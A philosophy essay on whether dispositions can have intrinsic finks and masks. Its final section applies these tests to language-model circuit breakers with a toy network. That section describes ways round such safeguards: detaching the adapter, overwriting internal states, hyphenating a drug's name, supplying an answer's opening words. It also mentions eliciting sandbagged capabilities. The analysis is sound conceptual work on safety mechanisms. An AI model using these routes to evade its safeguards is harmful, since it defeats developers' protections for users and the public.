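Sungho Choi had his own reason to deny that intrinsic finks are possible. Philosophers contrast dispositional properties, such as fragility, with categorical properties, such as being triangular. One traditional account of the difference was that only dispositional properties imply conditionals about what would happen. In 1974 D. H. Mellor pointed out that being triangular seems to imply one too, since if someone counted the corners of a triangular object, they would get three.

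Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, explains how Choi tried in 2005 to restore the distinction between dispositional and categorical properties. As Handfield spells out the proposal, conditions are ideal if the actual laws of nature hold and there are no extrinsic finks or masks. If an object has a dispositional property, then under ideal conditions it would give the response if it met the stimulus. The same is not true of categorical properties. Choi imagines a triangular object made of a substance that quickly makes it rectangular when anyone starts counting its corners. Nothing outside the object interferes, so conditions are ideal, but the count would not come to three even though the object was triangular before the count began.

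Choi's distinction therefore holds only if there is no similar case for fragility. If a fragile glass could have an intrinsic fink, it could fail to break when struck even in ideal conditions. Fragility would then behave just like triangularity. This gives Choi a motive for rejecting intrinsic finks, but a distinction's usefulness is weak evidence that it is correct.

He also offered an account of how people judge whether a thing has a disposition. They use two tests:

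- Conditional test: would the thing give the characteristic response if it met the characteristic stimulus?
- Nomic duplicate test: is it clear enough that a possible duplicate of the thing, under the same laws of nature, has the disposition?

Lewis's guarded glass fails the first test but passes the second, because a duplicate with no sorcerer nearby is clearly fragile. The enchanted glass also fails the first test, and it seems to fail the second. Duplicates share all their intrinsic properties, so every duplicate of this glass has the enchantment too, and apparently none is clearly fragile.

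Randolph Clarke has proposed several examples of intrinsic finks, which Choi argued in 2012 lead to absurd results elsewhere. Clarke argues that the tests contradict each other if something outside the object disables the fink. Suppose a second sorcerer stands next to a duplicate of the enchanted glass, ready to disable the enchantment if anything strikes the glass. The duplicate would break if struck, so it passes the conditional test. If that makes it clearly fragile, the original passes the duplicate test after all, even though it was supposed to be a clear case of a glass that isn't fragile.

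Choi could deny that the second glass is clearly fragile, arguing that the second sorcerer, like Martin's electro-fink in its forward cycle, would give the glass a disposition it didn't have before. This answer is reasonable if the sorcerer removes the enchantment. It is less convincing if he leaves the enchantment in place and only blocks its effect, because the glass would then break in the usual way, through the molecular structure it had all along.

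Ashwell uses the same kind of case to raise a deeper problem. Choi, Handfield and Bird say that the enchanted glass is not fragile because one of its intrinsic properties would prevent it from breaking. If an outside factor blocks the enchantment, that property would no longer prevent breaking, and they lose this reason for denying that the glass is fragile. But if the glass is fragile with the second sorcerer nearby and not fragile without him, then fragility depends on the surroundings and is not intrinsic. The duplicate test, however, assumes that duplicates have the same dispositions. Ashwell therefore argues that denying intrinsic finks undermines the main support for denying them. She concludes that anyone who wants to keep fragility intrinsic should accept that there can be intrinsic finks and masks.

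One possible reply is that the enchanted glass is not fragile because, if the enchantment worked through a process entirely inside the glass, it would prevent the glass from breaking. That is true whatever a second sorcerer is ready to do, so fragility can still be intrinsic. However, this reply doesn't obviously cover the fruit with Miraculin, because the protein changes how the fruit tastes by acting on the eater's taste buds, which are outside the fruit. If a spray stopped the Miraculin from acting on them, the same fruit would taste sour.

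### Everything inside the object counts

Handfield points out another limit of the duplicate test, one that Choi himself had noted. The test assumes that duplicates have the same dispositions, but some dispositions are extrinsic. Two soldiers can be exact duplicates, but the one behind a wall is less vulnerable than the one in the open. We therefore can't use the test to decide whether vulnerability could have an intrinsic fink.

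Handfield thinks a soldier without armour could stop being vulnerable in either of two ways. A sorcerer could enchant him so that, if anyone attacked him, he would grow scales before the blow landed. Or he could take growth hormones so powerful that any wound would heal before it endangered him.

To explain these judgements without the duplicate test, Handfield distinguishes the causal basis of a disposition from its supervenience base. The supervenience base is the set of properties that determines whether a thing has the disposition. For fragility, it includes having a thin, brittle outer layer and having a delicate internal mechanism. A particular fragile thing needs only some of these properties. The causal basis of its fragility consists of the ones it has that would help cause it to break.

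Handfield then proposes that the supervenience base of every disposition includes *all* possible intrinsic properties, or at least all those possible for the kind of thing that can have the disposition. On this view, calling a glass fragile means roughly that its overall intrinsic state would cause it to break if something struck it under ideal conditions. A fink has to interfere from outside the supervenience base, so no intrinsic property can be a fink. Adding an enchantment to a glass changes the state that determines whether it is fragile.

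Categorical properties have narrower bases. For example, whether an object is triangular depends only on its geometry. The strange substance in Choi's example is inside the object but isn't part of the base of its triangularity, so it can act as an intrinsic fink.

The base of an extrinsic disposition also includes some of the object's surroundings. Handfield stipulates, for example, that an object's weight is its disposition to produce a certain reading on a scale in its gravitational field. If a child follows the object around and meddles with any scale it is placed on, the child masks the disposition, because the child is outside the base. If the gravitational field changes, the weight itself changes, because the field is part of the base. Handfield also considers the limiting case of a disposition whose base includes everything in the world. Nothing would be outside the base, so the disposition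 could have no finks or masks, and the simple conditional analysis would be correct for it. He suggests that vulnerability may be such a disposition.

The proposal is hard to test against counterexamples. Suppose an object has a built-in jet engine that switches on whenever someone weighs it, so that the scale shows the wrong figure. Many people would say that the engine only interferes with the reading and doesn't change the object's weight, which would make the engine an intrinsic fink. Handfield replies that if so, weight in the ordinary sense is a categorical property, and that on his specially defined notion of weight, the engine does change the object's weight. This is consistent, but if any property with an intrinsic fink counts as categorical for that reason, no example could show that a disposition has one. Handfield accepts that his claim is about how we use the word "dispositional"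 and that it rests on intuitions about a few cases.

As Tugby notes, Ashwell also worried that a safeguard is redundant if the object doesn't have the dangerous disposition. For example, there seems to be no reason to enchant a glass that isn't fragile. An easy answer, which Tugby accepts as far as it goes, is that the glass would become fragile without the enchantment.

But Tugby argues that if removing the enchantment gives the glass a new disposition, we need to know where that disposition comes from. The removal may only take something away from the glass, and Tugby doesn't think an absence can give a thing a new causal power. He expects Handfield to reply that the glass has a new *total* structure. But every positive part of that structure was there already, so the only change is still that something is missing. Tugby thinks it is simpler to say that the glass had the disposition all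 along.

The strength of this objection depends on what a disposition is. If it is a distinct feature with its own effects, it is strange for one to appear when nothing has been added. But Handfield suggests that calling something fragile describes what its whole intrinsic state would lead to. If so, the description can become true when someone removes a part, just as a cup with a plugged hole starts to leak when someone pulls out the plug, even though nothing has been added.

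### The privileging problem

Handfield and Bird also argue that Martin and Heil would face a difficulty even if intrinsic finks were possible. Suppose that Saul, an ordinary person, is disposed to wither and decay within the next 200 years, and that two numbers are so large that adding them would take at least 200 years. Martin and Heil want to say that Saul is disposed to give the right answer to this sum too. He would then have two dispositions that could not both manifest.

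If we allow this, Saul has many conflicting dispositions. When asked for 189 plus 277, he is disposed to answer 466 because he has learned addition, but also 456 because his memory is poor. If being disposed to answer in line with a rule were enough for following it, he would be following both addition and a deviant rule on which 456 is correct. Martin and Heil therefore have to explain why one of these dispositions, and not the others, determines what Saul means by "plus". Handfield and Bird call this the privileging problem.

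Martin and Heil might say that the relevant disposition belongs to one component of Saul. Handfield and Bird compare this with a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display and an equally limited memory. Its processor can add any two numbers it receives, so one would need to upgrade only the display and the memory for the calculator to handle longer sums. One might therefore say that the processor carries out addition and that the other parts merely limit it. If some component of Saul's nervous system were like the processor, his memory would be extrinsic to that component and could fink or mask its disposition in the ordinary way.

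Handfield and Bird find three difficulties with assigning the disposition to add to a component of the brain that is free of interfering factors. First, every part of a brain is living tissue that decays, so no component is free of all these factors. Second, giving an answer is something a whole person does. Third, a component without memory could at most add one pair of digits at a time, plus a carried 1 where necessary. Adding longer numbers takes memory to combine those steps, so once we exclude memory because it interferes, what remains may not be disposed to add such numbers at all.

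Their third difficulty is that this answer only moves the problem from why one disposition of the whole is privileged to why one part is. The processor alone suggests one disposition, and the processor together with its limited memory suggests another. Martin and Heil would still need a principle for deciding which of the two determines what the whole calculator is disposed to do.

Handfield and Bird think future neuropsychology may well supply a principle for deciding which part counts as the one that adds. They mention evolutionary accounts of biological function as a possible source. On such an account, a part might count as the one that adds because what it did helped ancestors with that part survive. They object that no defender of the dispositional account of rules has yet offered such a principle.

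Their own view does not require choosing a part, because everything intrinsic to the object counts. But it still requires a boundary around the object. Even a human body does not always have an obvious boundary, since they and Fara disagree about whether milk in a man's stomach is intrinsic to him.

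## The case for intrinsic finks, and tests for finding them

In some proposed cases of intrinsic finks, the object's boundaries are undisputed. In 2008 the philosopher Randolph Clarke described a man who is strong enough to lift heavy objects, but who then acquires an intrinsic property that removes his strength whenever he touches one, before he can lift it. Until he touches one, he has the same muscles as other strong people. Clarke holds that the man is strong and that his strength is finkish.

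Clarke took an example of an intrinsic mask from his own childhood. When he was eight or nine, he got the ball in a game of American football, broke free of the defenders and ran for the goal, but dropped the ball on the way. According to *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, Clarke himself had both a disposition to carry the ball all the way if he tried and a disposition to drop it while running. On this occasion, the second disposition kept the first from manifesting.

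Sungho Choi, whose 2012 paper Tugby summarises, thinks people accept such examples partly because the object has a part that would normally give it the disposition, as the man's muscles would. People who accept the examples also use a parity argument. Internal and external finks both respond to the stimulus by removing the disposition. Philosophers agree that a live wire attached to an external fink is live until something touches it. According to the parity argument, it would be arbitrary to reach a different verdict just because the fink is inside.

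But moving a fink inside an object sometimes does seem to change whether the object has the disposition. In its forward cycle, Martin's electro-fink makes a dead wire live when a conductor touches it. Suppose a manufacturer builds the same device into the wire. The wire, device included, now seems disposed to conduct when touched, because it would do so without outside help. Lewis's reformed analysis gives the same result, since the device is now an intrinsic property that would join with the touch to cause the current. Defenders of the parity argument therefore have to explain why location matters when a fink supplies a disposition but not when it takes one away. Choi (2019), in *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks*, points out that the debate has concentrated on internal factors that work like the strong man's and has neglected those that work in the opposite direction.

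In 2009, Anthony Everett argued, with new examples, that there are intrinsic finks, masks and mimics. A mimic makes an object respond as though it had a disposition that it lacks. In a case from Lewis that many would call an external mimic, a man who hates styrofoam tears up any styrofoam dish as soon as he hears someone strike it, so the dishes end up broken when struck, though they aren't fragile in the usual way. Everett thought his example of an intrinsic fink had advantages over Clarke's. He concluded that such cases undermine recent attempts to revive the simple conditional analysis, as well as Choi's way of separating dispositional properties from categorical ones. Clarke's strong man, for instance, is strong but would lift nothing even in Choi's ideal conditions.

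### Disposed to break and disposed not to break

If the strong man is still strong, he has two opposing dispositions. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis called this kind of result surprising but unobjectionable. Suppose a glass has two intrinsic properties, B and B*. If someone struck the glass and it kept B, then B and the blow would cause it to break. If someone struck it and it kept B*, then B* and the blow would cause it to lose B, and so not to break. Each property satisfies the reformed analysis, so the glass has a finkish disposition to break if struck and also a disposition not to break if struck.

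Lewis claims that the glass has a disposition to break and another disposition not to break, which is different from the contradictory claim that it both is and is not disposed to break. On the simple conditional analysis, the two dispositions would be incompatible, because the same blow cannot both break the glass and leave it whole. On the reformed analysis, the two conditionals can both be true, because one supposes that the glass keeps B and the other that it keeps B*.

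In 2013 Choi examined several proposed examples of opposing dispositions and concluded that none works. He started from the idea that if something is incombustible, it seems to follow that it isn't combustible. That is hard to deny, but "incombustible" may just mean "not combustible", in which case we learn little from it about Lewis's glass. Lewis conceded that a glass with its own protective disposition may not be the best example for persuading someone who doubts that finks exist. The example of a sorcerer who watches over a glass avoids this difficulty because the protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer rather than the glass.

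### Rusting aluminium and falling birds

Choi's main objection in 2012 was that Clarke's reasoning leads to absurd results in everyday cases. He preferred these because people often have no clear intuitions about invented cases like the strong man.

Choi finds it plainly false that aluminium is disposed to rust or that a healthy bird is disposed to fall out of the sky. But if the strong man's muscles are enough to make him strong, the same reasoning implies both. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes metals rust, though in oxygen and moisture it quickly forms a dense skin of aluminium oxide that protects the metal underneath. It should therefore be disposed to rust, with its tendency to form the skin as an intrinsic mask. A healthy bird has a weight that would make most things fall, so it should be disposed to fall, with its wings as the mask.

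These are masks, not finks, because the bird keeps its weight while it flies. But philosophers who accept intrinsic finks generally accept intrinsic masks for the same reasons, so Choi's objection applies to both.

Clarke replied that one disposition masks another in the football game, but that in the cases of the bird and the aluminium, the property that looks like a mask has removed the disposition altogether. Choi answered that this is inadequate without a principle for telling the two kinds of case apart, and that it was far from clear what the principle could be. Choi's demand is reasonable, because without a principle, a defender of intrinsic finks could accept the examples that sound right and reject the ones that don't.

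### Temporary interference

In a 2008 paper about how a person's abilities can be masked, Michael Fara had already suggested that an intrinsic factor can fink or mask a disposition only if it is temporary. His example of a temporary factor is milk in the stomach of a man who can't tolerate lemons. Nobody would say that a rectangular brick is disposed to roll downhill, even though one could think of it as a sphere whose disposition to roll is masked by the outer parts that make it rectangular. Fara's explanation is that these parts are a permanent feature of the brick.

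The same principle would cover the aluminium and the bird, because aluminium always tends to form its skin and a healthy bird keeps its wings. The judgement about the strong man would depend on how long his condition lasted.

Choi replied with a brick that regularly changes from rectangular to spherical and back. While it is rectangular, it isn't disposed to roll, even though that shape is temporary. This suggests that Fara was right about the ordinary brick but for the wrong reason. A rectangular brick lacks the shape that would make it roll, and how long it stays rectangular makes no difference.

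Some lasting safeguards do seem to leave a disposition in place. *Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution* (Johansen 2025) discusses Ashwell's example of a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin, which anyone can swallow safely as long as the skin is intact. Peeling the berry seems to expose a poison that was already there, not to make the berry poisonous. Yet Fara's principle implies that the unpeeled berry isn't poisonous, because the skin is a normal part of the berry for as long as the berry exists.

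### Circumstances and the strength of a disposition

Simon Kittle starts from the claim that a stimulus and a response aren't enough to identify a disposition. He imagines Ally, a metallurgist who works in a laboratory at 10 to 20 kelvin, close to absolute zero. She sorts metal rods there by whether they break into pieces when she drops them from about 1.5 metres. At home, she sorts the things in her kitchen by the same test. A rod that breaks in the laboratory would survive a fall in the kitchen, so she would sort it differently there without contradicting herself. Even while it lies in her kitchen, the rod is disposed to break when dropped at extremely low temperatures, but it isn't disposed to break when dropped at household temperatures.

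Justin Fisher made a similar point in 2013 with a factory worker who wraps breakable objects in foam and a vandal who tries to smash them while they are still wrapped. The worker correctly thinks that every object is disposed to break when struck. The vandal finds that the wrapped vases are not disposed to break when struck, and she is also right, because she is interested in what happens when she strikes them through the foam.

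Kittle calls these conditions definitional circumstances. They specify which disposition we are talking about before we ask whether anything interferes with it. Lewis's clause about antidotes has the less basic purpose of excluding interference.

On this view, the claim that a bird is disposed to fall is incomplete. An unsupported bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum, and probably also 10 to 20 kilometres above the ground. Neither of these claims is absurd, but Choi's version sounds absurd because he has ordinary flying conditions in mind, in which every chance to fall is also a chance to fly.

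The young Clarke would score or drop the ball in the same circumstances, a game of youth football, so circumstances alone cannot distinguish his case from the bird's. Kittle therefore adds the strength of the link between stimulus and response, roughly the share of possible cases in which the response follows. An irascible man may lose his temper only half the time when someone provokes him. Choi's analysis does not allow such variation, because it requires the response in every ordinary case.

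If two responses exclude each other and the same cases count for both, one thing can have both dispositions only if the shares of cases they require add up to 100% or less. If a bird has to fly in 90% of cases to be disposed to fly, it can also be disposed to fall only if falling in 10% of cases or fewer is enough. Kittle thinks that flying and falling both plausibly require a high share, so the bird has only the disposition to fly. Touchdowns are rare even for good players, so a disposition to take the ball all the way may require a lower share. If scoring on 30% of runs is enough for that disposition, and dropping the ball on 20% is enough for a disposition to drop it, one boy can have both, and the second can mask the first.

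Under Kittle's rule, an object cannot have two opposing dispositions if both links are strong and the circumstances for one are the same as, or fall within, those for the other. "Fall within" covers cases such as a boy who drops the ball only in the rain. Rainy games are among the games in which he might score, so his disposition to drop the ball can still mask his disposition to score.

In *Against Intrinsic Interferers* (2017), Choi argues that Kittle's attempt fails and that no such distinction is in sight. Turyn reports an argument that Choi made the same year about the football example. A fair coin has a disposition to land tails that manifests half the time, so when it lands heads, nothing has masked that disposition. Choi says the young Clarke likewise had a disposition to score some of the time, and this was one of the times he didn't. If Choi is right, the example that best fits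 Kittle's rule contains no mask.

Turyn agrees with Choi about the football but thinks intoxication is different, because being drunk is an intrinsic state that interferes with what a person can do. This seems right. Drinking explains why a drunk player drops the ball more often than usual, so his drops aren't just bad luck. But intoxication wears off, and even Handfield and Bird, in the weaker version of their view, allow that a temporary intrinsic state can mask a disposition. The example therefore doesn't settle whether a permanent one can.

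Kittle's rule also doesn't help with the strong man. He loses his strength every time he touches a heavy object, so if the cases hold his intrinsic properties fixed, he lifts nothing in any of them and isn't strong by any standard. One could include cases in which he lacks the property that takes away his strength, but then it would seem fair to include cases in which the bird lacks wings, and the bird would be disposed to fall. So the rule allows intrinsic masks that work some of the time, but not an intrinsic fink that always works.

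### Batfink

Tugby develops a test based on an object's parts, using an imaginary robot called Batfink. The robot's body carries enough electric charge to kill any living thing that touches it, as long as its battery stays connected. But a built-in charge modulator disconnects the battery as soon as something living touches the robot, so people can touch it safely. Tugby thinks it is still natural to say that Batfink is disposed to electrocute them and that the modulator is an intrinsic fink.

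Someone who denies this has to say that Batfink would *become* disposed to electrocute people if an engineer removed the modulator. Tugby objects, as in the case of the enchanted glass, that the new disposition would have no source. He stipulates that removing the modulator doesn't otherwise affect the robot's internal make-up or essential functions, so Batfink gains no new positive property. At most, it gains a new total structure and the negative property of lacking a modulator.

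Tugby follows the philosophers David Armstrong and George Molnar in thinking that an absence can't be the causal ground of a disposition. Some philosophers hold that dispositions are basic features of things, and others identify them with underlying properties. On both views, a disposition depends on properties the object actually has at some place and time, whereas an absence concerns what is not there. People do explain events by absences, such as when they say a plant died because nobody watered it. Tugby accepts that this can be appropriate when we contrast what happened with what might have happened, but he thinks that, strictly speaking, only positive features are causes. He adds that the causal laws in physics mention only positive properties.

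Tugby thinks the new total structure isn't the source of the disposition either, because the only new thing about it is that Batfink has certain parts *and nothing more*, as when Armstrong says that a methane molecule consists of five atoms and that is all. Tugby treats the "nothing more" as another absence. He concludes that the disposition came from the parts we would expect, such as the battery.

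Lewis accepted intrinsic finks but would have rejected this argument for them. In *Finkish Dispositions*, he declined to require that causal bases be positive. He argued that everyone agrees absences make some difference to what happens, and that this difference is causal. Martin had said that absences are causally relevant but not causally operative, a distinction Lewis saw no reason to draw. Lewis's reformed analysis also supports Tugby's verdict without any argument about absences. The robot, Batfink, has a connected, charged battery, and if someone touched Batfink and the battery stayed connected, that person would be electrocuted.

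### Parts and removable finks

From the robot, Tugby derives two conditions. If an object meets both, it has an intrinsically finkable disposition:

- Part condition: the object has a part that we would ordinarily think gives it the disposition.
- Removal condition: someone could physically remove the alleged fink without otherwise making any positive change to the object.

Batfink meets both. Tugby then applies them to Choi's examples and accepts that the bird meets them too, since someone could remove its wings without adding anything. He does not count this against the test, because he thinks Choi is wrong about the bird. It has to work constantly to stay in the air, so in some sense it is disposed to fall. It has opposing dispositions and can manifest only one at a time. Tugby also doubts it would be absurd to say that most people are disposed to be poisoned by milk, with lactase acting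 as a mask.

Tugby's view of the bird fits the way some philosophers think about powers. As Johansen explains, Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum represent each power as an arrow that points towards an effect, with the arrow's length showing the power's intensity. Opposing powers combine as forces do, and the effect occurs only if the total passes a threshold. Gravity still pulls on a bird when its wings hold it up. But the claim that the bird is disposed to fall goes further, and Choi could reject it while accepting everything about the forces.

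Tugby agrees with Choi that aluminium has no disposition to rust, and says that the removal condition explains why. Aluminium forms a protective film when it oxidises. Someone could scrape off the film without adding anything, but a new one would form, so the interfering factor has to be the tendency to form the film. That tendency is in aluminium's nature, and a substance without it wouldn't be aluminium. One could make an alloy that offers little protection against corrosion, but alloying changes the metal's positive properties. An alloy of copper and aluminium, for example, is much harder than either metal.

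Tugby compares aluminium to Sydney Shoemaker's example of a knife-shaped piece of butter. Shoemaker says the butter has a *conditional power* to cut wood because it would do so if it turned to steel. The butter would need a positive change before it could cut wood, as aluminium would before it could rust. Tugby suspects that some hostility to intrinsic finks comes from confusing them with conditional powers.

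The test by itself doesn't show that aluminium isn't disposed to rust. Tugby offers the two conditions as jointly *sufficient* for an intrinsically finkable disposition, so an object that fails one of them might still have such a disposition for some other reason. To rule aluminium out, the removal condition would have to be necessary as well, but then the test might exclude some of the examples that defenders of intrinsic finks rely on. Clarke doesn't describe the strong man's weakness as a component that a surgeon could take out, and if removing it meant rebuilding his nerves, he would fail the removal condition just as aluminium does.

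Tugby accepts that the brick meets the removal condition, because someone could chisel the corners away, but he thinks it fails the part condition. A garden wall has brick-shaped parts, but in the everyday sense of "part" it has no spherical, star-shaped or butterfly-shaped ones. Likewise, a solid brick has no spherical part, even though we can imagine a sphere inside it. The same reasoning applies to Choi's shape-changing brick, which has no spherical part while it is rectangular.

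This answer works for a solid brick but not for every block. If a stone ball sits in a removable rectangular casing, the ball is a part in the everyday sense, and the casing comes off without any positive change. Tugby's test then implies that the whole block is disposed to roll. It seems more natural to say that only the ball is, and Handfield and Bird would agree, given what they say about the uranium pile. They could also say that the robot Batfink's body and battery are disposed to electrocute people but the complete robot isn't.

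The solid brick also raises a problem for Tugby's argument about absences. Chiseling it into a ball only removes material, but the ball is disposed to roll. If removing something can never create a disposition, the brick was disposed to roll from the start, which Tugby denies. If the new shape creates the disposition, removing the modulator might create one in Batfink too. Tugby could reply that being spherical is a positive property while having a structure without a modulator is not. But all the matter in the ball was already in the brick, just as all the parts of the altered robot were already in Batfink, so he would need to explain why the two cases differ.

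This removes the main reason Tugby gives for thinking that opponents of intrinsic finks can't explain what happens when a safeguard comes off. His conclusion that Batfink has the disposition could still be right, either on Lewis's grounds or because the charged battery seems so plainly dangerous.

### Holding one property fixed

Johansen's 2025 account avoids the problem that the strong man example raises for Kittle's. Like Kittle's, it measures dispositions by the share of possible cases in which a response occurs, but it holds only one of the object's intrinsic properties fixed and lets everything else vary, including the object's other intrinsic properties.

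Johansen starts with the fact that an object has some intrinsic property at a particular time and place, such as a vase being made of thin porcelain. The *contribution* of this fact is the set of all possible worlds, under the actual laws of nature, in which something at that time and place has the same property. These worlds can differ in other ways, such as whether the porcelain object is wrapped in foam. An object is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it has an intrinsic property for which the thing in the object's place gives that response in a large enough share of the contribution's worlds where the stimulus occurs. How large the share must be depends on the context in which someone uses the word for the disposition.

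The vase is fragile because thin porcelain objects break in a large share of the worlds where something strikes them. A green rain boot isn't fragile, because none of its intrinsic properties, including its color, has a lawful connection with breaking. Wrapping the vase doesn't change its porcelain, so the wrapped vase is still fragile.

Intrinsic safeguards make no difference either. Many things have the same chemical composition as the flesh of Ashwell's berry but no indigestible skin, and they reliably harm whoever eats them, so the berry is poisonous. This holds even if berries with such flesh always grow such skin in practice, because the laws of nature allow the flesh to exist without the skin. The strong man is presumably strong for the same reason, since most possible people with muscles like his can lift heavy objects.

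The account also gives a precise sense in which one disposition can oppose another. Johansen's example is John, who used to ramble when nervous and now stops himself by a constant effort of will. Suppose John's old tendency allows three worlds, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and his resolve allows w₂, w₃ and w₄. Together they allow only w₂ and w₃. If he rambles in w₁ and w₂ but not in w₃, the share of worlds with rambling falls from two-thirds to a half when we include his resolve. The resolve undermines the tendency to ramble without removing it, because the tendency's own set of worlds hasn't changed. Real sets of this kind are infinite, and philosophers haven't agreed on how to measure what proportion of an infinite set has some feature. Johansen assumes that a suitable measure exists, as do other philosophers who use proportions to analyse dispositions.

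The drawback of the account is that it brings back many of the dispositions that Choi finds absurd. Most unsupported things with a bird's weight fall, so if we hold only its weight fixed, the bird would seem to be disposed to fall. The result for aluminium is less clear because it depends on which feature of its microstructure we hold fixed and how large a share of cases we require.

Choi raised this kind of objection in 2017 with an example about rice. Suppose scientists discovered that every grain contains a lethal compound mixed with its antidote, and that nothing normally separates them. On an account like Johansen's, rice would be poisonous. Choi objects that we call things poisonous so that we know what is safe to eat. If an internal antidote made no difference to whether a food counted as poisonous, we would often have to know a lot about the food's internal structure to tell whether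 it was.

Johansen replies that in ordinary conversation people usually mean what Ashwell calls *superficial* dispositions. To find these, we hold *all* of an object's intrinsic properties fixed. The rice isn't superficially poisonous, because everything exactly like it contains the antidote. A host who tells guests that the rice isn't poisonous means that they can safely eat it. If a guest mentions the compound, the host can agree that the rice is poisonous, though not in a way that should worry anyone.

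Superficial dispositions are close to what Handfield means by dispositions in general, since he also counts everything inside the object. The two sides could agree that the rice contains something that would kill if it acted without the antidote, and that the rice as a whole is safe. Johansen suggests that if an object can have such a disposition-like influence and still lack the disposition, the dispute over intrinsic masks is largely about how to use the word "disposition". Someone who shares Choi's view could adopt the account as a theory of that influence and keep "disposition" for the superficial kind.

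## Applying the tests to safeguarded models

The philosophers who proposed tests for intrinsic finks were not writing about language models. Applying their tests to circuit breakers and other safeguards is new, and the verdicts below are inferences that those philosophers might reject. The verdicts also depend heavily on which object one tests. A made-up network, small enough to work out by hand, illustrates the options.

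### A toy network

The network has two stages. The first has two weights, 3 and 4, and multiplies each by its input, which is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. A harmful request therefore produces the state (3, 4). The second stage, the reader, has weights 0.6 and 0.8. It multiplies each number in the state by the matching weight and adds the results:

score = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

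The network gives a harmful answer whenever the score is above 2, so it answers this request.

Suppose a developer reroutes the harmful state with an adapter that adds 1 to the first stage's first weight and subtracts 7 from its second. The same request now produces (4, −3), which is at right angles to (3, 4). The score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0, so the network no longer answers. Harmless requests still produce (0, 0). The adapter doesn't change the reader, which would still score 5 if it received (3, 4).

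Another developer leaves the first stage unchanged and sets both of the reader's weights to 0, so the score is 0 whatever the state is. This removes the disposition, because nothing in the network responds to the harmful state any longer.

Someone who only sends requests can't tell the two altered networks apart, but the networks respond differently when someone changes their internals. The rerouted network's score returns to 5 if someone detaches the adapter, or leaves it on and overwrites the state with (3, 4) just before the reader uses it. Overwriting the state in the network with the zeroed reader has no effect. Its harmful answer returns only if someone replaces the reader's weights, by training it or by copying the old ones from a backup, and both methods supply what was missing. Real circuit breakers can be harder to bypass than the toy one, since the adapter may disturb the state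 again after someone has edited it, as *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* found.

The intact reader has a rough counterpart in real models. Zou and colleagues put adapters only in layers 0 to 20 of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, so the last 11 of each model's 32 layers kept their original weights. If those layers receive a harmful representation, they may still be able to turn it into harmful text.

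The toy network is misleading in two respects. First, putting the state at a right angle to this reader's weights makes it useless only to this reader. A second reader with weights 0.8 and −0.6 would give the rerouted state a score of 5, so a network with both readers would lose one route to the harmful answer and gain another. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis describes a similar case, a glass that, if struck, would lose one causal basis for fragility and immediately gain another, so it would still break. He counts the glass as fragile, but not finkishly so.

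Second, the toy network makes relearning look equally easy after rerouting and after removal. Adding (0.32, −0.24) to the rerouted network's reader raises the score to the threshold of 2, and so does adding (0.24, 0.32), a change of the same size, to the zeroed reader. This is because the reader contains only two numbers. A model that has never learned the facts about a pathogen lacks far more than two numbers, and O'Brien and colleagues found that such models take much longer to retrain than models with a circuit breaker.

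### Fink or mask?

Friend's *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions* analyses dispositions with equations that show how some variables depend on others, partly to deal with masks. A neural network is already a set of equations, so we can say exactly where a safeguard acts, but it is less obvious which part of the network is the causal basis of the harmful answer.

According to Alexander Bird's *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004), a disposition manifests when its causal basis acts together with certain further conditions, usually in the environment. On his account, a fink removes the basis, while a mask interferes with the further conditions. In a language model, the basis could be in the weights or in the activations.

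If the causal basis of the harmful disposition is in the weights, a circuit breaker cannot be a fink, because the weights do not change while a model answers and a harmful request therefore removes nothing from them. Bird points out that a person can take an antidote, which is a mask, long before swallowing the poison, whereas a fink has to act after the stimulus and before the manifestation. A circuit breaker's timing is like the antidote's, since its adapter is in place from the end of training. So if the weights have a harmful disposition at all, the circuit breaker masks it.

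Now suppose the basis is a pattern of activations that would lead to harmful text if nothing disturbed it. When Zou and colleagues put hyphens in a drug's name, the rerouted Mistral-7B began producing the harmful content before its representations diverged from the original model's. Here the computation enters a harmful state and then loses it, so the circuit breaker looks like a fink. Bird says a fink can work only if the manifestation takes time and requires the disposition to last until it occurs. Both conditions seem to hold here, because the model writes an answer one token at a time and the harmful pattern has to persist throughout.

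Sometimes the harmful state never forms. In the toy network, the first stage produces (4, −3) directly, so (3, 4) never occurs. Strictly speaking, a fink then has nothing to remove, and the adapter only prevents the computation from acquiring a harmful disposition. Real cases can be less clear. In the example where testers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, the rerouted Llama-3-8B's representations matched the original model's in an early layer and diverged in later ones. One could say that the harmful state never formed, or that an early stage of it formed and the later layers removed it.

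Bird gives an example of the same difficulty in a person. An irascible man believes that anger is a sin. When provoked, he might take a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, which would be a fink because it changes the neurophysiology behind his irascibility. Or he might bite his tongue, which Bird would regard as a mask. The circuit breaker affects a running computation much as the drug affects the man's mood. But if the drug wears off and he is just as irritable the next day, it has not changed his temperament, which corresponds to the model's weights.

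A circuit breaker can therefore be a fink for one thing and a mask for another. The firefighters in Handfield and Bird's example, by contrast, both fink and mask a single disposition of one building.

The two descriptions also differ in whether the interference is intrinsic. If the disposition belongs to a pattern of activations, the adapter acts on that pattern from outside, so it is an extrinsic fink, which Handfield and Bird accept. If the disposition belongs to the complete set of weights, the adapter is part of what has the disposition and would have to be an intrinsic mask, which they reject. They could consistently say that the adapter finks a brief disposition in the computation while the model as a whole has no harmful disposition.

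### What Lewis's analysis implies

Under Lewis's reformed analysis, a thing has a disposition if it would give the response when the stimulus arrived and the causal basis stayed in place for long enough. If a running computation has reached the state (3, 4) and that state lasted until the reader used it, the score would be 5 and the harmful answer would follow. The computation is therefore disposed to produce that answer.

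Supposing that the weights stay in place changes nothing for the rerouted network as a whole, because they would stay in place anyway. The score would still be 0, so the network is not disposed to answer. These verdicts are consistent because they are about different objects. But Lewis's analysis as it stands does not support the claim that a circuit-broken model has a masked disposition to give harmful answers.

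They also cannot apply the first verdict to an idle model, because Lewis requires the object to have the basis when the stimulus arrives, and an idle model has no harmful activations. The analysis therefore assigns the harmful disposition only to a computation already under way, and perhaps only for a fraction of a second.

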